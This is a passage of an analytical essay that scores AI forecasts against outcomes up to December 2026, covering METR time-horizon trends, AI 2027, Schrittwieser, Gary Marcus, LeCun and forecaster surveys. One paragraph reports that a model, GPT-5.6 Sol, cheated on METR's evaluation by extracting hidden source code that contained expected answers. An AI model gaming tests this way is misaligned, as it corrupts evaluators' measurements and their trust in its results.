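In August 2026 the dates moved slightly earlier again. A median that moves both ways is more reassuring than one that always stays three years off, though only some of the change in 2026 came from new measurements. Kokotajlo concluded from METR's data that the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that judgment alone brings the date forward by about six months, a third of the total change.

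By August the group had a second method, based on uplift. It assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers at the leading companies twice as productive, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20:

(20 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 19, or about 4.2 doublings, which takes 21 months

That gives the spring of 2028, but the starting value is very uncertain. An uplift of 1.2, the upper figure Kokotajlo took from METR's study of developers, moves the date to the spring of 2029. An uplift of 4, the figure from Anthropic's staff survey, moves it to September 2027.

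A third method, based on revenue, gave a similar date, and Kokotajlo was struck by the agreement. The agreement would be more impressive if different people had chosen the inputs. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at results from the simple uplift model before setting his own numbers for it. The group also specified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which makes them harder to score because the group could blame regulation if the automated coder is late.

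### METR's trend and month-long projects

METR's own forecast, from March 2025, was more cautious. METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and said that if this continued to the end of the decade, AI systems would be able to carry out month-long projects on their own. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour at 50% success. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 7.4 doublings more, so the trend would reach it in mid-2029.

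The horizon has grown much faster than that. METR had noted in the same paper that growth might have sped up in 2024. The table compares later measurements with a horizon that started at one hour in February 2025 and doubled every seven or every four months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took the measurements from METR's data file.

| Model | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured at 50% success | Measured at 80% success |
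|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 4 hours | 11 hours | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

By September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the seven-month trend would have put the time horizon at about 7 hours and the four-month trend at about 27 hours. In its November update, METR estimated that such models had a horizon of about a work week. Forecasts based on the seven-month trend were too pessimistic. A speaker in CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* used it to predict a full day's work at 50% success in early 2027, but models reached that level about a year earlier. Ryan Greenblatt expected the horizon to double every 170 days, which would bring it to two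 weeks around the start of 2028. At the latest pace, it would reach two weeks in early 2027.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added more tasks and shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, partly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had been timed with people, and the other task lengths were estimates.

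The future of the trend is disputed too. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimated that growth was about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. The reason was that developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing once the share is large. METR's November update gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

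### Schrittwieser's eight-hour day

Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who previously helped develop the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, made a forecast with a much nearer deadline. In an analysis published on 27 September 2025, he predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour working day by mid-2026, according to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* (2025). He compared talk of an AI slowdown to the early reactions to COVID-19, when politicians and journalists ignored an exponential trend.

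The forecast came true early, measured at a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour time horizon in February 2026, though its 95% confidence interval began at about 5 hours. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April, had an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, so its lower bound was longer than a working day.

How much Opus 4.6 alone proves depends on how its time horizon is calculated. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the model's horizon drops to 7 hours and 11 minutes if publicly available tasks are left out. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. The horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, which flattens the curve, raising the 50% horizon and lowering the 80% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its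 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this was a strictly better performance. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

At 80% success, Schrittwieser's forecast was wrong. Mythos Preview had a horizon of 3.1 hours, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.7. The 80% standard is closer to what an employer would need, since few people would delegate a day's work to someone who fails half the time. For recent models, the 50% horizon has been four to ten times as long as the 80% horizon. If that also holds for the models with a one-week horizon at 50%, their 80% horizon is now between 4 and 10 hours, and the forecast may have come true by this standard too, a few months late.

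Cheating made later measurements harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

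An eight-hour horizon also represents less than a full day of ordinary work, because METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs and the people it timed knew little about the projects. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Rob Wiblin treats the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AI forecasting. The trend shows that agents are getting better at long, well-defined tasks, but not how soon they will be able to run a project.

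### Why the trend forecasts did better

Schrittwieser's forecast came true on a reasonable reading, METR's is ahead of schedule, and *AI 2027* was late by a factor of about 1.5. Most of the executives' claims with deadlines did worse. One reason is that a measured trend limits what a forecaster can plausibly predict. In 2025 Mustafa Suleyman said that agents able to act over "infinitely long time horizons" would basically exist by the end of 2026. Schrittwieser extended a measured curve from about two hours to eight, which took two more doublings.

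The trend forecasts also had easier targets. A time horizon can rise as soon as a lab has a better model. An agent can replace a programmer or a shopkeeper only if customers and managers also trust it and somebody reorganizes the work around it. Schmidt might have done better by predicting only test scores, and Schrittwieser would have failed if he had predicted that agents would do a day of an engineer's job. Commercial interest explains less of the difference between the forecasts, since Schrittwieser's employer sells agents too.

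Giving a number doesn't make a forecast accurate. One forecaster in *2025 in AI predictions* expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, by the end of 2025, but the best model got 37.2%. The SWE-bench forecast was also too high. A percentage can't keep rising at the same rate as it approaches 100, and some of the remaining unsolved problems on SWE-bench Verified had faulty tests. Time horizons have no such ceiling, although METR keeps running out of tasks long enough to measure them.

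Self-grading probably makes *AI 2027*'s record look slightly better than it should. The authors decided which predictions to count, estimated uplift themselves, and judged vague passages "fairly accurate" without having said in advance what would make them wrong. But they also chose the lower of two averages for their headline and disclosed the faulty graph. An outsider could check the figures for SWE-bench, revenue and company value, and would find one bad miss, one success and one delay. That record is somewhat worse than "most qualitative predictions are on pace", but not very different.

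A bigger problem is that the first year was an easy test. The scenario's growth starts slowly and steepens as AI takes over the research, so in 2025 it was hard to distinguish from an ordinary exponential trend. The corrected time-horizon curve, which METR's measurements matched at the end of 2025, reaches about three work weeks at 80% success by the end of 2026. If the best models are now at 4 to 10 hours, their time horizon has to double another 3.6 to 4.9 times to reach that level. At the current rate, this would happen in late 2027 or early 2028, a delay ratio between 1.4 and 1.7. The time-horizon forecast, which was on time after nine months, would then be about as late as the rest of the scenario.

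### Scoring the trend forecasts

"Mid-2025" counts here as lasting until the end of August, because the authors themselves accepted a model from that month.

| Claim | Time allowed | Deadline verdict | Has it happened by 6 December 2026? | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 5 months | False | Not by the end of 2025 | At least 1.8 |
| *AI 2027*: assistants struggle for users in mid-2025 | 5 months | True | Yes | 1 or less |
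| *AI 2027*: $18 billion in revenue by the end of 2025 | 9 months | True | Yes | 1 or less |
| *AI 2027*: a company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | 3 months | False | Yes | About 2 |
| *AI 2027*, corrected curve: three work weeks at 80% success | 21 months | Not due until 31 December 2026 | Very probably not | Above 0.95 |
| *AI 2027*: superhuman coder in March 2027 | 24 months | Not due | No | Above 0.8 |
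| METR: month-long projects by the end of the decade | 57 months | Not due until the end of 2029 | No | Above 0.35 |
| Schrittwieser: an eight-hour day at 50% success | 9 months | True | Yes | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Schrittwieser: an eight-hour day at 80% success | 9 months | False | Possibly | Above 1 |

METR's claim was conditional on the trend of the previous six years continuing, but the trend sped up. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a month of work in the first half of 2027, in less than half the time METR allowed. AI 2027 predicts a superhuman coder at about the same time. Kokotajlo and Lifland now expect even the weaker automated coder later than that, so they no longer expect their own scenario to happen on time.

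## How skeptics' claims score by the same rules

Most bullish claims with short deadlines were false at the deadline. Some skeptics who predicted this have good records, but skeptics' records vary because they made different kinds of claims. Suppose an agent books a complicated trip for the first time, two years later than a start-up promised. A skeptic who said "not by that date" was right, and one who said "not reliably" may still be right. One who said that no system built on a language model would ever do it was wrong.

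Seven skeptical claims meet the selection rule used for the bullish ones. Three are by Gary Marcus, so the results here depend heavily on his record. The other four come from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University; Andrej Karpathy; and the research company Gartner. LeCun's claim fits the rule least well because it was about language models in general, though skeptics have often applied it to agents.

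### How reliable is "reliable"?

Marcus gave high confidence to his forecast in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that agents would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". This was true at the end of 2025, when the best agents failed at most simulated office tasks and nearly all freelance projects. Agents weren't reliable at programming either, which is hardly a narrow use. Cognition's customers were still rejecting a third of Devin's changes that autumn.

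Marcus didn't say how often an agent must succeed to count as reliable, and the threshold makes a large difference. On METR's curve, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% success rate on 12-hour tasks and an 80% success rate on 70-minute tasks. Extending the curve gives about five minutes at 95% and 20 seconds at 99%. METR can't measure success rates that high precisely, but the curve shows how a bullish observer and a skeptical one can test the same model and both conclude they were right.

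A claim that agents can't do something reliably can stay true for a long time while agents improve, especially if the skeptic raises the standard without saying so. Marcus's claim is still true for professional work in general, judging by the freelance tests and Epoch AI's tests of agents on its own work.

### The ten Marcus–Brundage tasks

Marcus's more precise forecast in the same list was that no single system would solve more than four of ten tasks by the end of 2025. The tasks come from a bet he had just made with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* says that Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has built the system.

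The assessments below are rough, because nobody has published a test of all ten tasks under the bet's rules.

| Task | Can AI do it on 6 December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Plausible |
| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond the literal text | Probably |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality with nothing invented | Doubtful |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Partly |
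| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Plausible |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Not shown |
| Write a Pulitzer-caliber book | No |
| Write an Oscar-caliber screenplay | No |
| Make a paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discovery with little or no human help | Disputed |
| Convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Very probably |

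Agents have had partial success at games. According to Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play that June, not far from the time a typical ten-year-old would need. But the game is over twenty years old, and there are many guides to it online. In the card game Slay the Spire, agents with software written for the task won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI used a complex board game in July to test whether models improve with practice, and that the results also suggested models struggle to learn from experience.

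Agents' writing has improved less than their mathematics. Planned Obsolescence counted the year's new proofs as a success, but said that agents wrote poorly and doubted that they could explain their results well enough for a leading journal.

The strongest evidence for Brundage comes from mathematics. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Claude. Marcus (2026) called this "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, but pointed out that Alpöge had guided the work for months, so it would not count as a discovery made with little human help.

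A month earlier, OpenAI had released a broad range of new results from an internal model. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the procedure or the failure rate. He thought the model could be a real step toward AGI, or just a clever use of a proof checker that wouldn't help outside mathematics. The judges would also have to decide whether any of the results is "paradigm-shifting".

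They may have to settle that question to decide the bet. If AI still can't write a Pulitzer-caliber book or an Oscar-caliber screenplay at the end of 2027, Brundage needs it to do all eight other tasks, including the discovery. If AI had an independent 90% chance at each of the eight, its chance of doing them all would be only 43%. The chance is probably higher than that, because a better model would likely help with several tasks at once.

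Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, which is a fair bet only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. The odds slightly overstate what he risked, because each man will donate his own stake whoever wins, and the loser only gives up the choice of charity. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on the public forecasting site Metaculus gave Brundage a 17% chance in the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. If he loses, a forecast of 91% gets a Brier score of 0.83 and a forecast of 17% gets 0.03. If he wins, the scores are 0.01 and 0.69.

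Marcus's forecast about the ten tasks came true. *2025 in AI predictions* found that by the end of 2025 AI could perhaps pass the reading test, but could not pass four of the ten tasks. By a generous count of the table above, AI may have passed four since then, so it is now close to what Marcus ruled out for 2025.

### LeCun on compounding errors

In talks in 2023, LeCun argued that language models have a basic flaw because they write one token at a time. Each token has some chance of leading away from every correct answer, and if the model can't recover, long answers fail for the same reason as AutoGPT's long runs. He thought only a major redesign could fix this.

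As with agents, the argument fails when a system can detect and repair its mistakes. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Marcus says is 250,000 pages long, is an extreme example. If each page had a one in a thousand chance of a fatal error, the chance of a correct proof would be less than one in 10¹⁰⁸. Alpöge and Claude succeeded because they used Lean, a program that rejects any step that doesn't follow from the previous ones.

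LeCun's argument that errors must compound is much stronger without the word "must". In a 2025 basic bookkeeping test that Marcus cites, models tracked account balances over a year of real transactions, and their errors tended to compound. A wrong ledger entry looks like a right one, so the model has no cue to go back and correct it.

Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checking would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. The success of coding agents and the trouble other office agents had in 2025 fit that prediction well. The prediction is also more useful than LeCun's version, because it identifies the kinds of work in which agents will probably improve first.

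### Kambhampati on planning

Kambhampati argued in 2024 that language models can't plan or check their own plans, though they can suggest plans for another program to check. His group tested models on puzzles such as restacking blocks in a given order, because a conventional program can verify every answer.

That September, Kambhampati's group tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved about 98% of the standard puzzles, about 53% of puzzles in which the names of the objects and actions were disguised, and about 24% of much longer puzzles. The group classed o1 as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model", so its results didn't have to count against Kambhampati's claim about language models.

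The distinction is reasonable, since o1 was trained differently. But the public and most companies selling agents call both kinds of system language models. In that ordinary sense, the claim was true of the models Kambhampati had tested, but within a year it was false for short puzzles. By 2026, agents were also completing a simulated year of running a vending machine, which is hard to do without some planning.

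The remaining claim is about efficiency. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a planning study in which a system combining a neural network with explicit rules used almost a hundred times less energy than one based on a language model. Marcus also notes that the researchers built the combined system specifically for that purpose, while a language model can at least attempt almost anything.

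### Marcus's later view of Claude Code

Marcus made the broadest claim about method in August 2025. He expected agents to eventually become one of the greatest time-savers in history, but seriously doubted that language models would "ever yield the substrate we need". He preferred neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with the kind of explicit rules and symbols used in ordinary programs.

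After the source code of Claude Code leaked, Marcus called it "the biggest advance in AI since the LLM" in a piece with that title, though he also wrote that it "ain't perfect, or even close". He credited its conventional code, especially a 3,167-line section with 486 branch points, where fixed rules determine what the program does. He had recommended combining neural networks with rule-based code for 25 years, so he saw Claude Code as a "massive vindication".

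He has a point about the design. The agents that work best rely on conventional software, including test suites, command lines and proof checkers. A language model with none of these would program poorly.

But AutoGPT had conventional code around its model too, and agents became useful mainly when developers put better models into much the same loop. The leaked code therefore doesn't show that the rules were the main reason agents became useful. A fair test would be to run Claude Code's scaffold with a model from 2023. If Marcus is right, it should perform much more like today's Claude Code than like AutoGPT.

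His claim is hard to score because it depends on what counts as a language-model agent. If Claude Code counts, it at least partly refutes the claim, given how important he says Claude Code is. If the conventional code around the model means it doesn't count, then almost no agent since AutoGPT counts either, and the claim applies to very little that anyone sells.

### Karpathy's decade and Gartner's cancellations

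Karpathy's and Gartner's claims aren't due yet. In October 2025, Karpathy said that the industry should speak of the decade of agents rather than the year of agents. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him as calling the remaining problems in building AGI difficult but "surmountable" and saying that "it just feels like a decade to me". This is a rough central estimate, so an arrival after eight or twelve years wouldn't make it wrong. It is also milder skepticism than that of the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who in the same collection puts AI that can do any human intellectual task "decades away or longer".

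In June 2025 Gartner forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or poor control of risks. That could happen even if agents improve quickly, because a company that abandons its own agent to buy a better one has cancelled a project. Gartner also predicted that agents would make 15% of everyday work decisions by 2028, so it was more skeptical about companies' plans than about agents. Scoring the cancellation forecast will require a count of projects and a definition of "cancelled" that outsiders can check.

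| Claim | Kind of claim | Time allowed | Deadline verdict | State on 6 December 2026 | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, January 2025: agents far from reliable | Not reliably | 12 months | True | Still true of most professional work | Above 1.9 |
| Marcus, January 2025: at most four of the ten tasks | Not by this date | 12 months | True | AI is close to the limit or past it | Above 1 |
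| LeCun, 2023: errors must compound | Not with this method | No limit | None | False where the system can check its work | None |
| Kambhampati, 2024: language models can't plan | Not with this method | No limit | None | False for short puzzles, if reasoning models count | None |
| Marcus, August 2025: language models won't support reliable agents | Not with this method | No limit | None | Disputed | None |
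| Karpathy, October 2025: about a decade | Not by this date | About 120 months | Not due until 2035 | Pending | Above 0.11 |
| Gartner, June 2025: over 40% of projects cancelled | Cancellation by a date | 30 months | Not due until the end of 2027 | Pending | Above 0.57 if not |

Marcus's two claims with short deadlines were right. The claims about method scored much worse, and their defenders can count them as correct only by defining "language model" more narrowly.

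### Why "not yet" is usually right

Skeptics who make short-term predictions have a built-in advantage, since most striking events don't happen in any given year. Suppose a breakthrough has a 20% chance of arriving each year. A skeptic who says "not this year" every January will be right four times, on average, before being wrong once, while someone who says "this year" will have the opposite record. Neither has shown any skill, and the skeptic is wrong in the year the breakthrough arrives, when being right matters most.

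AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent forecasts with settled results, and four of them failed. The exception was the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A person who answered "no" to all five without reading them would have scored 80%.

In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. But nearly all 17 were predictions that something would continue or wouldn't happen, such as that copyright lawsuits would go on, models would still make things up, and AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. Few people who followed the subject would have predicted otherwise, so his score owes a good deal to the kind of predictions he made.

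A skeptic earns more credit by disagreeing with other forecasters and being right. In January 2024, a prediction market put the chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5 before 2025 at 76%. In March, Marcus predicted either no GPT-5 that year or a disappointing one, and OpenAI didn't release it until August 2025. A forecaster who gave a 90% chance of no release in 2024 would have put almost four times as much probability on the actual outcome as the market's 24%. Someone who was 99% sure that AI wouldn't replace a tenth of all workers in one year would gain almost nothing over other forecasters.

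His forecast about agents in 2025 falls between these two cases. Predicting that a new technology would be "not reliable" was safe, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Salesforce were predicting nearly the opposite that same month.

The advantage shrinks for more distant deadlines. In 2023 Jessica Taylor, quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, predicted that AI in 2025 would probably still fail at some word puzzles that are easy for people, such as writing 20 words with a set number of repetitions. She later marked this false and said she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

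### Turning Marcus's 2024 predictions upside down

Marcus considered all seven of his main predictions for 2024 correct, with a possible qualification because of OpenAI's o3 model. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, checked them by writing the opposite of each and asking which version better described the year. Where neither fit perfectly, he gave partial credit.

| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score |
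|---|---|
| There will be 7 to 10 models at the level of GPT-4 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 |
| Price wars | 1 |
| Little lasting advantage for any company | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 |
| Modest lasting adoption by companies | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **3.25 of 7** |

Stating the opposite of a prediction exposes those that sound right only because nobody has said what would make them wrong. The opposite of "7 to 10 models" is "fewer than 7 or more than 10", and Habryka counted over 20. But stating the opposite doesn't settle what the original prediction meant. Habryka scored "no massive advance" as false because of the new reasoning models. Marcus replied that he deserved credit for naming GPT-5 as an explicit yardstick when many people thought it was imminent.

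Marcus is right on a narrow reading and Habryka on a broad one. Giving Marcus a point for the narrow reading would raise his total to 4.25. The two also disagreed about profits, because Habryka included the chipmaker Nvidia, while Marcus meant the companies that build models. On adoption, Habryka pointed to the rush of companies trying AI, and Marcus answered that trying AI is not the same as adopting it. Habryka thought a total of four would be defensible and five a considerable stretch. Seven is much too high, since even Marcus conceded that his range for the number of models was too low.

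Inverting a prediction doesn't correct for the advantage of predicting that something won't happen yet. The prediction "No robust solution to hallucinations" gets a full point, though hardly anyone expected a solution within the year.

### A dataset of 2,218 claims

Seven predictions are too few to judge a writer who has published hundreds of articles. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) used language models to extract 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's posts and score them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Claude judged every claim. As a cross-check, ChatGPT grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared them with AI companies' documentation.

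Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked. He did best on specific technical weaknesses, such as security flaws. Claude judged 57% of his 120 claims about hallucinations to be supported. He did worst on the collapse of the AI market, where Claude judged 41% of his 63 claims to be contradicted. Marcus had already admitted in his review of 2024 that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", having doubted that OpenAI would raise another big funding round.

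The market result may be too harsh. An undated prediction of a crash isn't false just because the crash hasn't come, and the same applies to a bullish "eventually". The scoring also ended months before the stock market correction that Marcus mentioned in November 2026. By March, the evidence did contradict any claim that the crash would have happened by then.

Programmers on the forum Hacker News raised several objections, and the creator's replies appear on Frontpage, a site that republishes the forum's discussions. One critic asked why anyone should trust verdicts that no person had checked. The creator answered that the data were public and invited people to report errors. The critic replied that this left the work to others. A related objection was that using a language model to judge claims about language models is circular, and the creator admitted to having no clean answer to it.

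Another programmer looked up individual verdicts and found no reasons or sources attached. One of the claims marked as supported was that Tesla's product names mislead customers and could cause deaths. The creator said evidence for this existed, such as government investigations, but agreed that the dataset contained none of it and was closer to "a structured first draft than a final verdict". The overall pattern was still defended in the replies, on the grounds that a large gap between topics is informative even if any single verdict is doubtful.

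That defense works only if the claims are worth counting, and many are trivial or matters of opinion. One reader found that the supported claims included "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand". A writer can raise such a score by stating more obvious facts. Marcus's correct claims about hallucinations also don't support the conclusions he drew from them. Several readers complained that he moves from true observations about models' mistakes to predictions that the whole approach is reaching its limits. The creator agreed that Marcus's overall accuracy was "a distraction", because the evidence was weakest for his claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, and he had made more of them as the evidence against them grew.

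## What larger collections of forecasts show about both camps

Marcus and the executives who promised agents each chose what to predict. In a survey or forecasting tournament, everyone answers the same questions, including the dull ones, and often gives a probability or range. This makes it possible to test calibration, although the participants may not be typical.

### The AI 2025 survey

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents came through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, which analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, 73% had worked on or studied AI, most of them for five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040.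 Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

Five questions were about scores on SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath and three other tests: RE-Bench (seven open-ended problems in machine learning, on which a strong reference solution scores 1), Cybench (40 tasks from professional hacking competitions) and OSWorld (simple jobs on a desktop computer, such as adding page numbers to a document). The table gives the pace for each question, calculated the same way as for *AI 2027*. A pace of 1 means as much change as the median respondent expected.

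| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

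These people were more bullish than almost anyone else, but AI still improved at least as fast as they expected on four of the five tests. They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, where many expected scores close to the maximum but the best score was 81%. Faulty problems don't fully explain the shortfall, since Epoch AI found that at least one model could solve 87% of the problems. Respondents also expected the companies to earn only about half as much revenue as they did, and the public to be far more worried than it was.

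Some of the misses came from outdated starting figures. AI Digest had told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they hadn't known that a model had already reached 45% in a US government test. If respondents had expected the same 27-point gain from 45%, they would have forecast 72%, which would have halved the gap between their forecast and the actual score.

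The revenue figure was out of date too, because OpenAI's share of it dated from August 2024. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold. Applied to the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI later estimated for the end of 2024, that growth gives $21.8 billion. The old figure therefore accounts for about 40% of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year, which few people expected.

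The combined median forecast for FrontierMath landed within a point of the result, but only because two errors nearly cancelled. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement were about 30 points too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10 points too high.

Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its models. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, so the Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. They average 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

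But the third verdict is debatable, because OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025 and AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) had said the question could no longer be settled. Without that question, the average is 0.14, which is quite good. A few yes-or-no questions can't measure calibration when a single ruling changes the result this much.

### Were the respondents overconfident?

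In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini invited people to record their expectations in his own survey. He had noticed that many people he talked to held very confident opinions about the future of AI. He thought they would have been just as confident five years earlier, before progress that surprised many of them.

Some respondents to the AI 2025 survey gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, 77% for FrontierMath, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. Across all seven questions, about 77% of the 906 ranges contained the result.

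That is very close to 80%, but the 906 ranges are weaker evidence than 906 independent tests would be, because all the ranges for one question depend on the same outcome. With only seven outcomes, another surprise like the one about revenue would have lowered the average noticeably. People who give a range may also think harder about uncertainty than those who don't. Still, these respondents were far better calibrated about test scores than one would expect from Carlini's impression of confident talkers.

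### Short timelines, long timelines and fear of AI

People who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 gave higher forecasts for the tests than people who expected this later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The first group averaged −0.01 and the second 0.06, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.39).

The survey included hardly any skeptics, so this result doesn't show that they did as well as bullish forecasters. Most of the second group still expected such machines before 2040, a view Marcus or LeCun would call wildly optimistic about language models.

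Binksmith and colleagues also charted the forecasts by how dangerous respondents thought AI was, but the published scoring compares respondents only by their timelines, so it is unknown whether the worried respondents were more or less accurate than the others. Three quarters of the respondents were worried, so the good median forecasts for the tests came largely from them, and worrying about AI at least didn't prevent them from making sensible short-term forecasts.

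Forecasters at AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, did well. The organization's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st of 413, or 8th of the 138 who answered before o3, and two colleagues came 10th and 16th. These are only the staff members who agreed to be named, and Lifland stayed off the public ranking because he was in charge of judging the outcomes. All three did worst on a test of coding or machine learning, where they expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified.

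### Ajeya Cotra's 2025 and 2026 forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who now works at METR, came third, but she still criticized many of her answers in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on every test except FrontierMath, for which she had registered her forecast a week before o3, and had underestimated revenue, which she expected to be $17 billion. Cotra noted that this reverses the usual complaint that AI forecasters underestimate test scores and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice.

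In January 2026 she gave an 80% chance each to five tasks that AI might manage by the end of the year, and a 20% chance each to five harder ones. If she is well calibrated, about four of the first group and one of the second should come true. Her count in August was as follows:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon like a ten-year-old: yes | Match top players at Slay the Spire 2: no |
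| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party: unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests: no |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: nearly | Make a film fit for a festival: no |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour story game: probably | Make an excellent ten-hour game: no |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem: yes | Write a paper for a top journal: disputed |

With more than four months left, this was close to what Cotra's probabilities implied for the whole year. She judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. But she pointed out that she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI than other work.

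Her forecasts for measured trends were too low this time. She expected about 80% on the original FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94% by September. In January, her median forecast for METR's time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6's result, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that she expected it to pass 100 hours by December. METR's November estimate of about one work week lies between her two forecasts. If the year ends near that figure, she will have been too cautious in January and then overreacted to one impressive model, much as people did with FrontierMath after o3.

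### The 2022 tournament

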